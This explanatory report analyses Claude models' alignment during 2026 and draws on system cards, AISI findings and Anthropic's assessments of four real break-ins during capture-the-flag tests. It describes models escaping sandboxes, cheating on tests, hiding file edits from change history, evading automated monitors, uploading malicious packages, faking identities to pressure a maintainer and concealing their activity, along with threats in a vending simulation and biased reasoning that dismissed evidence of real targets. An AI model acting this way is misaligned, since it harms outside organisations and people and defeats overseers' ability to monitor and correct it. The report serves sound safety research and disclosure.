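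Another company, Andon Labs, had an early version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business against other Claude models. The instructions said that only the most profitable agents would keep operating. The model got a competitor to depend on it for supplies, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off those supplies. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 did anything similar. Andon Labs did not have the chance to test the final version, which may have been milder.

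### Mythos 5 and the weakened sandbox

The decline from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 looked minor in June, but much larger after a later test. For that test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

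The spring tests of Mythos Preview had measured whether a model could escape from a well-built sandbox. Escaping a weak sandbox takes less skill, so the result depends more on whether the model will respect a boundary it could easily cross. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is probably too small to mean anything, but Mythos 5's rate was about twelve times as high as either.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs during AISI's July security tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both testing organisations found it the most aggressive model they had tested.

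In the June audit, Mythos 5 had nevertheless ranked ahead of every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. A likely reason is that the audit averages over many situations, from flattery to fraud, while Mythos 5 behaves worst in long security tasks that offer a tempting way around the rules. Mythos Preview may also have had the same weakness without anyone having measured it, since the three sandbox figures do not cover that model.

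### Does more skill produce better conduct?

Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's improved scores partly to changes in training. It also thought the more powerful model was better at telling what a situation called for. The second explanation is plausible, because a model has to understand that a server belongs to someone else before it can decide to leave it alone, and a weak model may not notice. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5, one of its less capable models, are consistent with this. It reported that Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 but less aligned than the recent Opus and Mythos models.

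The later models fit the earlier pattern less well. Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at security but behaved slightly worse. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost all security tests but did slightly worse in the audit. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 at security and left the weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. These results would be hard to explain if skill alone made conduct better or worse.

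Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence about the effect of training. Anthropic saw its most serious incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview, before it introduced some of its most effective training changes. The final version did better on the destructive-action test. In the outside sabotage test, the rate of continuing fell from 12% in the earlier version to 7% in the later one. Skill may also have changed a little between versions, but much less than it changes between generations.

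A model can also understand a rule and still break it. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity (the values its network computes as it works) during actions that broke rules. They often found signs that the model recognised the action as a violation while taking it, even when its written reasoning did not mention this, and they reported the same of Mythos 5. Better judgement would have helped little in those cases, because the model already had the relevant knowledge.

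Training probably matters more than skill. The evidence is still indirect, because a developer usually improves its training methods and its model's abilities at the same time. Mythos 5 is useful evidence mainly because, in its case, the two did not improve together.

### How OpenAI's models compare

Anthropic designed its internal audit for Claude models, so its scores can't be compared with those of other developers' models. It has published a smaller version, Petri, that works with any model. For the April comparison, Anthropic ran 362 investigations on each model and averaged the scores given by three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic chose and ran these comparisons itself, although using rival models as judges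 reduces the risk of bias.

AISI looked for cheating in security tests, which it defines as using a method that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model in its sample, including Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI saw no clear trend with capability, and it too concluded that training methods have a large effect.

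The cheating was hard to detect from what the models wrote. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. The automated monitor that counted the cheating may have missed cases, so the published rates are lower limits. AISI adds that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In such cases, poor alignment also makes measurements of skill unreliable.

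### Suspecting a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a system able both to recognise tests and to deceive could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently after release.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore looked at Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Given its other evidence, Anthropic considered this rate low enough for it to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models.

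Two later figures for Mythos 5.2 are higher, but each measures something different. The first is from the model's system card, quoted by the forum writer cheema in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). A judge model scored the internal evidence from 1 to 10, and 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6, which means the suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice. The second is from AISI's own tests, where a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

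The 43% comes from a series that uses one method, in which Opus 5 scored 32%, Mythos 5.1 35% and Opus 5.5 36%. Scores in that series did rise, but more modestly than 29%, 43% and 96% suggest, so it would be a mistake to read those three figures as a steady rise.

Nobody has published how much suspecting a test changes what Mythos 5.2 does, and cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving out both the size and the direction of the effect. The direction matters because a model might be more careful than usual when it suspects a test of its alignment, but less careful in a hacking exercise if it believes that everyone it could harm is imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The paper's tests showed that Mythos 5 often gave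 invalid reasons for believing it was in a simulation.

This makes the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagreed in October over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the tests. Opus 5.5 provides a little evidence against test awareness as the main cause, because it left the sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 even though suspicion affected its choices less often. But these two behaviours were measured in different tests, and both models may have been suspicious enough to affect the results.

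Researchers can check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signs of that suspicion during the test. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do the same, because governments and independent testers who see only a model's answers may soon be unable to verify strong claims about its safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its assessment.

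### The 24-hour check before internal use

Tests can also miss bad behaviour because they are too short. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as routine evaluations looked acceptable. It was worried enough about Mythos Preview's abilities to add a 24-hour period in which only a small group could use the model while specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They ran a larger version of the audit, replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights.

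The model refused to steal the weights even under pressure, and the team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own. However, the model sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, and it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. The team recommended going ahead, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. In one case, an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not show up in the project's change history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions.

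Anthropic later worked out why the check had missed this. Its automated investigator has trouble simulating the very long working sessions in which such behaviour tends to occur. The worst actions are also rare, so a short test is unlikely to include one. A small group of testers can't produce the variety of work that a whole company does, and the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

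Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems, but its numbers look very different from test scores. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, the separate outputs it produces during a session. Anthropic later reported the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1's attempts to work around safety controls. These figures do not conflict with the 39% in a weakened sandbox, because testers design each scenario to elicit this behavior, while most ordinary work gives the model nothing to break into. Since both figures are upper limits, they also can't show which model behaved better.

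Anthropic still thought the 24-hour check was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools its staff use. It attributed the increase in incidents mainly to staff using Mythos Preview much more widely, and to a lesser extent to worse behavior in the early versions.

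## Why a better-aligned model can carry more risk

Early versions of Mythos Preview caused nearly all of the incidents inside Anthropic, but even these versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the extra danger came from the model's capabilities and from the new work people gave it.

### The argument and the mountain guide

Anthropic gives three reasons why more capable models can carry more risk. First, they can do more harm when they act badly, whether from a bad motive or a dangerous misunderstanding of a request. Anthropic thought this especially true of a model so good at cybersecurity. Second, when they use complex tools, they often choose methods that an ordinary user would not expect, so a casual check reveals less about what they are doing. Third, because they usually do well, people can get more out of them by granting wider permissions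 and more autonomy, so they have a reason to supervise the models less.

Even when the model's conduct improves, total risk will rise if the three effects together outweigh the improvement.

Anthropic compares the model to a careful, seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would. Clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and can be taken to the most remote and dangerous parts. The added danger can outweigh the guide's greater caution.

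The comparison explains the effect of harder work well, but it fits the other two claims less well. The danger on a climb comes from the mountain, and a guide's skill mostly reduces it. A model's skill can itself be the danger, since an agent that is better at finding flaws may also find more ways out of a badly built sandbox. Clients also choose their climb and know roughly what they are risking, whereas the patients in the clinics' database never agreed to any risk. A guide leads one party at a time, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weaknesses in judgement.

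### A worked example

The argument is easier to test as a multiplication:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of out-of-bounds actions × average severity × share not stopped

Severity here is the harm one action would do if nothing stopped it. The share not stopped is what gets past filters, sandboxes and human reviewers.

Suppose the clinics' booking company replaces an older agent with a newer, better-behaved one, and measures harm in hours of repair work.

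| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Rate of out-of-bounds actions | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Out-of-bounds actions | 82 | 40 |
| Average severity | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Share not stopped | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm | 41 hours | 80 hours |

The newer agent's rate of bad actions per task is lower by a factor of 10.25. If the company stops the same share of bad actions as before, a 10.25-fold increase in tasks times severity cancels that improvement. Here the agent gets five times as many tasks and each bad action does four times the damage, a 20-fold increase, so expected harm nearly doubles. The engineers may not notice at first, because they now see 40 bad actions a year instead of 82.

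To get back to 41 hours, the company would have to stop about 74% of the actions instead of half. If reviewers missed 60% of the actions because the newer agent's methods were unfamiliar, the total would rise to 96 hours.

Per task, however, the newer agent does less harm. It causes about one minute of repair work, compared with two and a half minutes for the older one. If the older agent had done all 5,000 tasks, the company would have spent 205 hours on repairs, even at the lower severity. Anthropic's argument is therefore about models as people actually use them, and is not a reason to keep the older agent for work the company was going to do anyway.

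Anthropic's August risk report uses a similar breakdown. As quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it splits each risk into the probability of an event, the expected harm if it happens, and the fraction of that harm that remains unmitigated. Counting harm is more accurate than counting actions, since a filter could stop nine trivial actions out of ten and miss the tenth, which would have caused most of the harm. Mowshowitz accepts the breakdown as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because its quantities are so hard to measure. That is a fair objection to using it as a forecast, but the breakdown still helps show which part of the risk a piece of evidence concerns.

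### Rates in tests and rates in use

The 0.8% in the example matches Mythos Preview's failure rate in the destructive-action test. The rate on everyday work is probably much lower, because the test used unusually risky jobs and counted giving up as a failure. Anthropic's monitors found clear cover-ups by early versions of the model in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, though the company warns that the rate may be higher where there is more to hide.

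A test can also be too small to catch a rare failure. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, an audit of 2,300 runs would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of including such an incident, even if it reproduced the same conditions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth break-in.

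### How well each claim holds up

One incident supports the claim about severity. A simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method, unprompted, on several obscure but public websites. A weaker model would probably have failed to escape, so it would have had no method to publish.

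Other incidents required little skill. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it put internal technical material on a public web page. Opus 4.6 could presumably have done the same with the same permissions. The severity of these incidents depended mainly on what the model could access, so greater skill makes only some failures worse.

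The claim about oversight has the least direct support, because Anthropic gives no measurement of how well people follow the model's methods. The closest evidence is about automated monitors. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without an automated monitor detecting it, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did so 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview.

By then, Anthropic had also replaced its main monitor, Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview could get past the old monitor 15% of the time. Mythos 5.1 got past the new one 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. The better monitor therefore made up for the model's gain only when the model used extended reasoning. Anthropic's claim is about casual checking, and people who only glance over an agent's work don't get better at catching problems the way the monitor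 did.

The claim that better-aligned models are given harder work and less supervision has the best support. After seeing how reliable Mythos Preview was, Anthropic used it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than it had given earlier models. It continued this pattern with Mythos 5.2, which it says helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Commercial pressure encourages companies to make these choices, but a company can still keep a better agent on the old tasks, with the old permissions and reviews, and retain most of the benefit of its better conduct.

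### When better conduct does lower the risk

The argument can fail if permissions limit severity. Suppose the booking company gives its agent only a copy of the code, on an isolated machine with no patient records. The worst the agent can do is ruin the copy, however skilled it is. With severity fixed, expected harm would rise only if the company gave the newer agent more than ten times as many tasks.

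Such a limit works only if the agent can't get around it. Anthropic lists the model's ability to work around restrictions among the reasons its April risk rating went up. The model failed to get out of a properly configured sandbox, so the limit probably holds unless engineers have left mistakes that a skilled agent could find.

The argument can also fail if better judgement prevents the worst errors first. Suppose 80 of the older agent's 82 out-of-bounds actions would each take half an hour to repair, and the other two would take 21 hours each. The average is one hour, as in the table. Now suppose the newer agent takes only eight such actions in the same 1,000 tasks. If it no longer makes the serious errors, all eight are minor and would take four hours in total to repair. If it still makes the two serious errors, along with six minor ones, the total is 45 hours. The rate has fallen by the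 same amount in both cases, but in the second the average severity has risen to more than five hours without any increase in the agent's skill.

Some evidence suggests that better alignment can reduce risk. The final Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but Anthropic saw none of the severe misbehaviour that early versions had shown. Anthropic also saw fewer reckless actions with Mythos 5.1, and the largest group of related problems was the model destroying its own work, which usually matters less than destroying someone else's. The company attributes the improvement partly to better alignment and partly to stronger controls on destructive tools.

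The break-ins disclosed in July were rare, but they affected real organisations, so the models still made serious errors in some settings. Security tests without cyber safeguards differ greatly from ordinary office work, and judgement that improves in one may not improve in the other.

### Anthropic's ratings from February to November

Anthropic's overall ratings measure something much narrower than the harm in the worked example. In its April update, Anthropic asked whether the model, acting on its own, could raise the chance of major harm from later, more powerful AI. Its example of a very large increase is a rise of at least half in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe. Repairs to a booking server don't count, so a company's expected harm could double without changing the rating.

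| Month in 2026 | Model | Rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

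The February figure comes from Anthropic's earlier risk assessment, and the July one from Mowshowitz's review of the Opus 5 system card, *Claude Opus 5*.

Anthropic based its April rating on separate judgments of how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better alignment and monitoring lowered the estimated risk, while the model's greater skill and autonomy raised it. Anthropic also gave less weight than usual to its good experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these posed significant safety risks at the time, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

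The June rating briefly appeared as "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document.

In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of its assessment after disclosing the security-test incidents, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It had not found that greater skill or wider use made a catastrophe more likely, so the change is weak evidence for the three-part argument. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In the formula, both the rate and the share not stopped were therefore higher than Anthropic had thought.

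The August rating also covered Anthropic's Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic uses it internally and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Much of the assessment concerns such internal use. One of the report's supporting claims is that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company.

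The rating stayed at "low" in September because none of Anthropic's updates for Mythos 5.1 implied a significant increase in risk. The same was true of Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but says such judgements come down to "vibes". In that account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data on a moderately more capable model and then decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

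### How outsiders read the argument

Some outside readers find the argument sound. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* uses it to explain how average scores and risk ratings can move in opposite directions. When people rely more on a more powerful model, its typical behavior can improve while its remaining failures do much more harm.

Mowshowitz accepts the August rating but not all the reasoning behind it. One component of the risk, deliberate tampering that makes a model misaligned, was already rated "low", so the total could hardly have been lower. Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would catch a badly misaligned model. The company did not notice about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is a strong objection, because an estimate of the share not stopped is unreliable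 if the developer doesn't know what got through.

Mowshowitz also argues that the report focuses on deliberate harm and neglects incidental harm, such as the damage OpenAI's models did to their own training process. Anthropic's definitions do include unintended harm if the action behind it was misaligned, so the gap is smaller than he suggests. But the definitions leave out honest mistakes and sloppy work, and a highly capable agent with wide permissions can do a lot of damage through either.

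Another worry is that companies use the ratings to excuse releases. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold or work around it when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and warns that people rationalise when they are in a hurry to release a model. Anthropic released public models of the Mythos class under both the "very low" and the "low" rating, so the higher rating did not prevent a release. In April Anthropic argued that the benefits to defenders justified risks that seemed manageable, and urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. But the three-part argument is a poor excuse for release because, if it is right, calling a model the best-aligned so far is little evidence that releasing it is safe.

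Others may think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Isaac Evans of Semgrep made that complaint about the alarm over Mythos, though he meant its hacking skills, not its alignment. The figures for harm per task partly support the complaint, since a user who switches to the better-aligned model and changes nothing else is probably safer. So does Anthropic's own belief that the August evidence probably justified a lower rating.

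Outsiders have had little chance to settle the matter. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the transcripts and incident records behind it. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms.

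## Recklessness and biased reasoning in the Claude break-ins of 2026

Four Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during seven test runs, which led Anthropic to raise its risk rating to "low". Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. Between those dates, it changed its mind about how far the models were at fault.

### Telling recklessness from an honest mistake

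In its September assessment, Anthropic found both reckless actions and biased reasoning about the evidence in the break-ins. A model can be reckless without being biased, for example if it correctly concludes that a server belongs to a stranger and attacks it anyway.

A model that is supposed to attack a practice server could end up attacking a real company for different reasons, though the attack would look much the same to the company in each case. If everything the model could see was consistent with a practice server, it made an honest mistake. If the developer ordered an attack on that company, the model obeyed a bad instruction, and the developer carries most of the blame. If the model attacked in order to use the company's machines for its own purposes, such as storing a copy of itself, it was pursuing a hidden goal.

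Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing the evidence and running the model again. A model that made an honest mistake should stop once it's clear that the target is real. A reckless model carries on, and a biased one finds reasons to dismiss the new evidence. A hidden goal is harder to test for, but it might show up as steps that don't help with the assigned task.

### The four break-ins

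All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access. This was false, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected. Anthropic also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. As usual in such tests, the cyber safeguards were off. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

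The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work because of another set-up error, and the model tried it seven more times during the run. It also searched more widely, took control of a machine belonging to an outside organisation and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

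In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent most of the session failing to get the flag from the practice system, then found the real company's application on the internet. It downloaded users' records, read their chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. In July, Anthropic considered this incident's impact the most serious of the three it knew about.

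Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, an online library that Python programmers use to share and install code. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

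The fourth model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors, broke into one company's system and downloaded files. Later it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped. It was the only one of the four models to stop because of what it had learned about its target.

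By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It found the January incident only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no further case of similar severity.

Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal in any of the incidents. Even Mythos 5's search for money was a step towards the flag, and none of the models tried to conceal its actions or work with other agents. The models were partly following instructions, since Anthropic had told each of them to break into something. But nobody had told them to attack these organisations, so the main question is whether they made an honest mistake.

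### Mythos 5 in the UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in late July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so an accidental connection does not explain the incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and counts 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

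In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

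AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

The model's conduct here was in some ways worse than in Anthropic's four incidents, because it deceived real people and covered its tracks. But it still seems to have done so to complete its assigned task. Concealment is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden goal than it may seem, since a model can also hide its actions because exposure would stop it from finishing the task.

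AISI's test had faults. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It says it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

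In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI's later experiments make an honest mistake look less likely. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, but the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

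### Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript

During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real and that publishing the package would then be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. When security scanners later installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

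Anthropic tested whether the model could have read the evidence correctly by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it had attributed the evidence to the simulation, and in the other 27% it had ignored whether the evidence was real.

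These figures are not fully comparable. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model only raised the subject when it came up in its reasoning. The copies also hadn't read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a fair reason to expect a simulation. That reason should have weakened as evidence of the real internet accumulated, but the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic tested this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model. Soon after the model committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. Within about 200 further actions the share had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

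Claude's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

Anthropic tested for recklessness by editing the transcript and letting the model continue. When the edits made the signs of a real system clearer just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whether or not the signs were clearer. In one replay, it wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that the model was "proceeding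 regardless".

When the results explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have had some objection to attacking a target it knew was real, but a careful person would have needed much less proof before deciding not to publish malware that strangers might install.

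Reminding the model of the rules worked well at first, but the effect weakened as the model took more turns. Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one more turn, and in 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues mainly because it has already started. It saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the research model. If rules in the original instructions lose their effect in the same way, a limit stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may do little by the end.

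It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanations. In 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly called the environment simulated, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words detected signs that the environment was real. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

The explanations were convincing enough to mislead a monitor. Anthropic has an offline monitoring system that reviews transcripts after the fact. When run on the PyPI incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it tested.

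### The other two models had different problems

Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. It almost never checked this. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether the permission covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

Opus 4.7 was reckless in not asking the obvious question of whether it had permission, but it responded to explicit prohibitions when Anthropic added them in replays. Extra proof that the company was real made no difference, and the model continued to interact with the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator stopped it completely.

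The research model considered whether the situation was real more seriously than Mythos 5 did, but it was also biased. It recognised 31% of the evidence from its tests as real, while a separate copy that saw the same items in isolation recognised 66%. When questioned afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias. Its decision to stop was also partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays.

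Both the research model and the early Opus 4.6 might not have misbehaved if they had been able to quit. When Anthropic gave the research model an approved way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### Operational failure or misalignment?

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It argued that the models had been told there was no internet and had then mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. It also noted that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real, and took this as grounds for cautious optimism.

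By 31 August, Anthropic had identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one. These were recklessness and motivated reasoning, which it later called biased reasoning. In September it went further and described the models' actions as misaligned. It now says its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. It attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

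The experiments weakened both of the July arguments. Mythos 5 could recognise real evidence when shown it out of context, and its behaviour hardly changed when the evidence became clearer, so a reasonable false belief is a poor explanation for what it did. The research model's decision to stop turned out to be uncommon, so it was not good evidence that newer models behave better.

The operational explanation of how the models reached real systems is still correct. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It now requires outside testers to check that isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each challenge can be solved. It also tells them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

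How much the models were at fault varies by case. The early Opus 4.6 case comes closest to an operational failure, since the model tried eight times to abandon the task, although it gave little thought to whose machine it was entering. The misleading company name partly excuses Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 has the weakest excuse, and its conduct in AISI's tests makes it hard to blame everything on Irregular's set-up.

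Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Anthropic has developed exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting this. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such exercises out of the released model's training. It has not found a single root cause, but suspects that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

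Nearly all the evidence about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incidents look. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, and signed an agreement giving METR access to further transcripts and to staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered Anthropic's risk report and was not part of this investigation. For now, the best outside evidence comes from AISI, which examined its own incident but found the same kind of invalid reasoning in the same model.

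### How newer models behaved in a simulated repeat

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would behave. In one, the model faced a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Other scenarios involved ordinary technical work, such as software engineering, that the model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

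| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag test | Tried to leave the sandbox during technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
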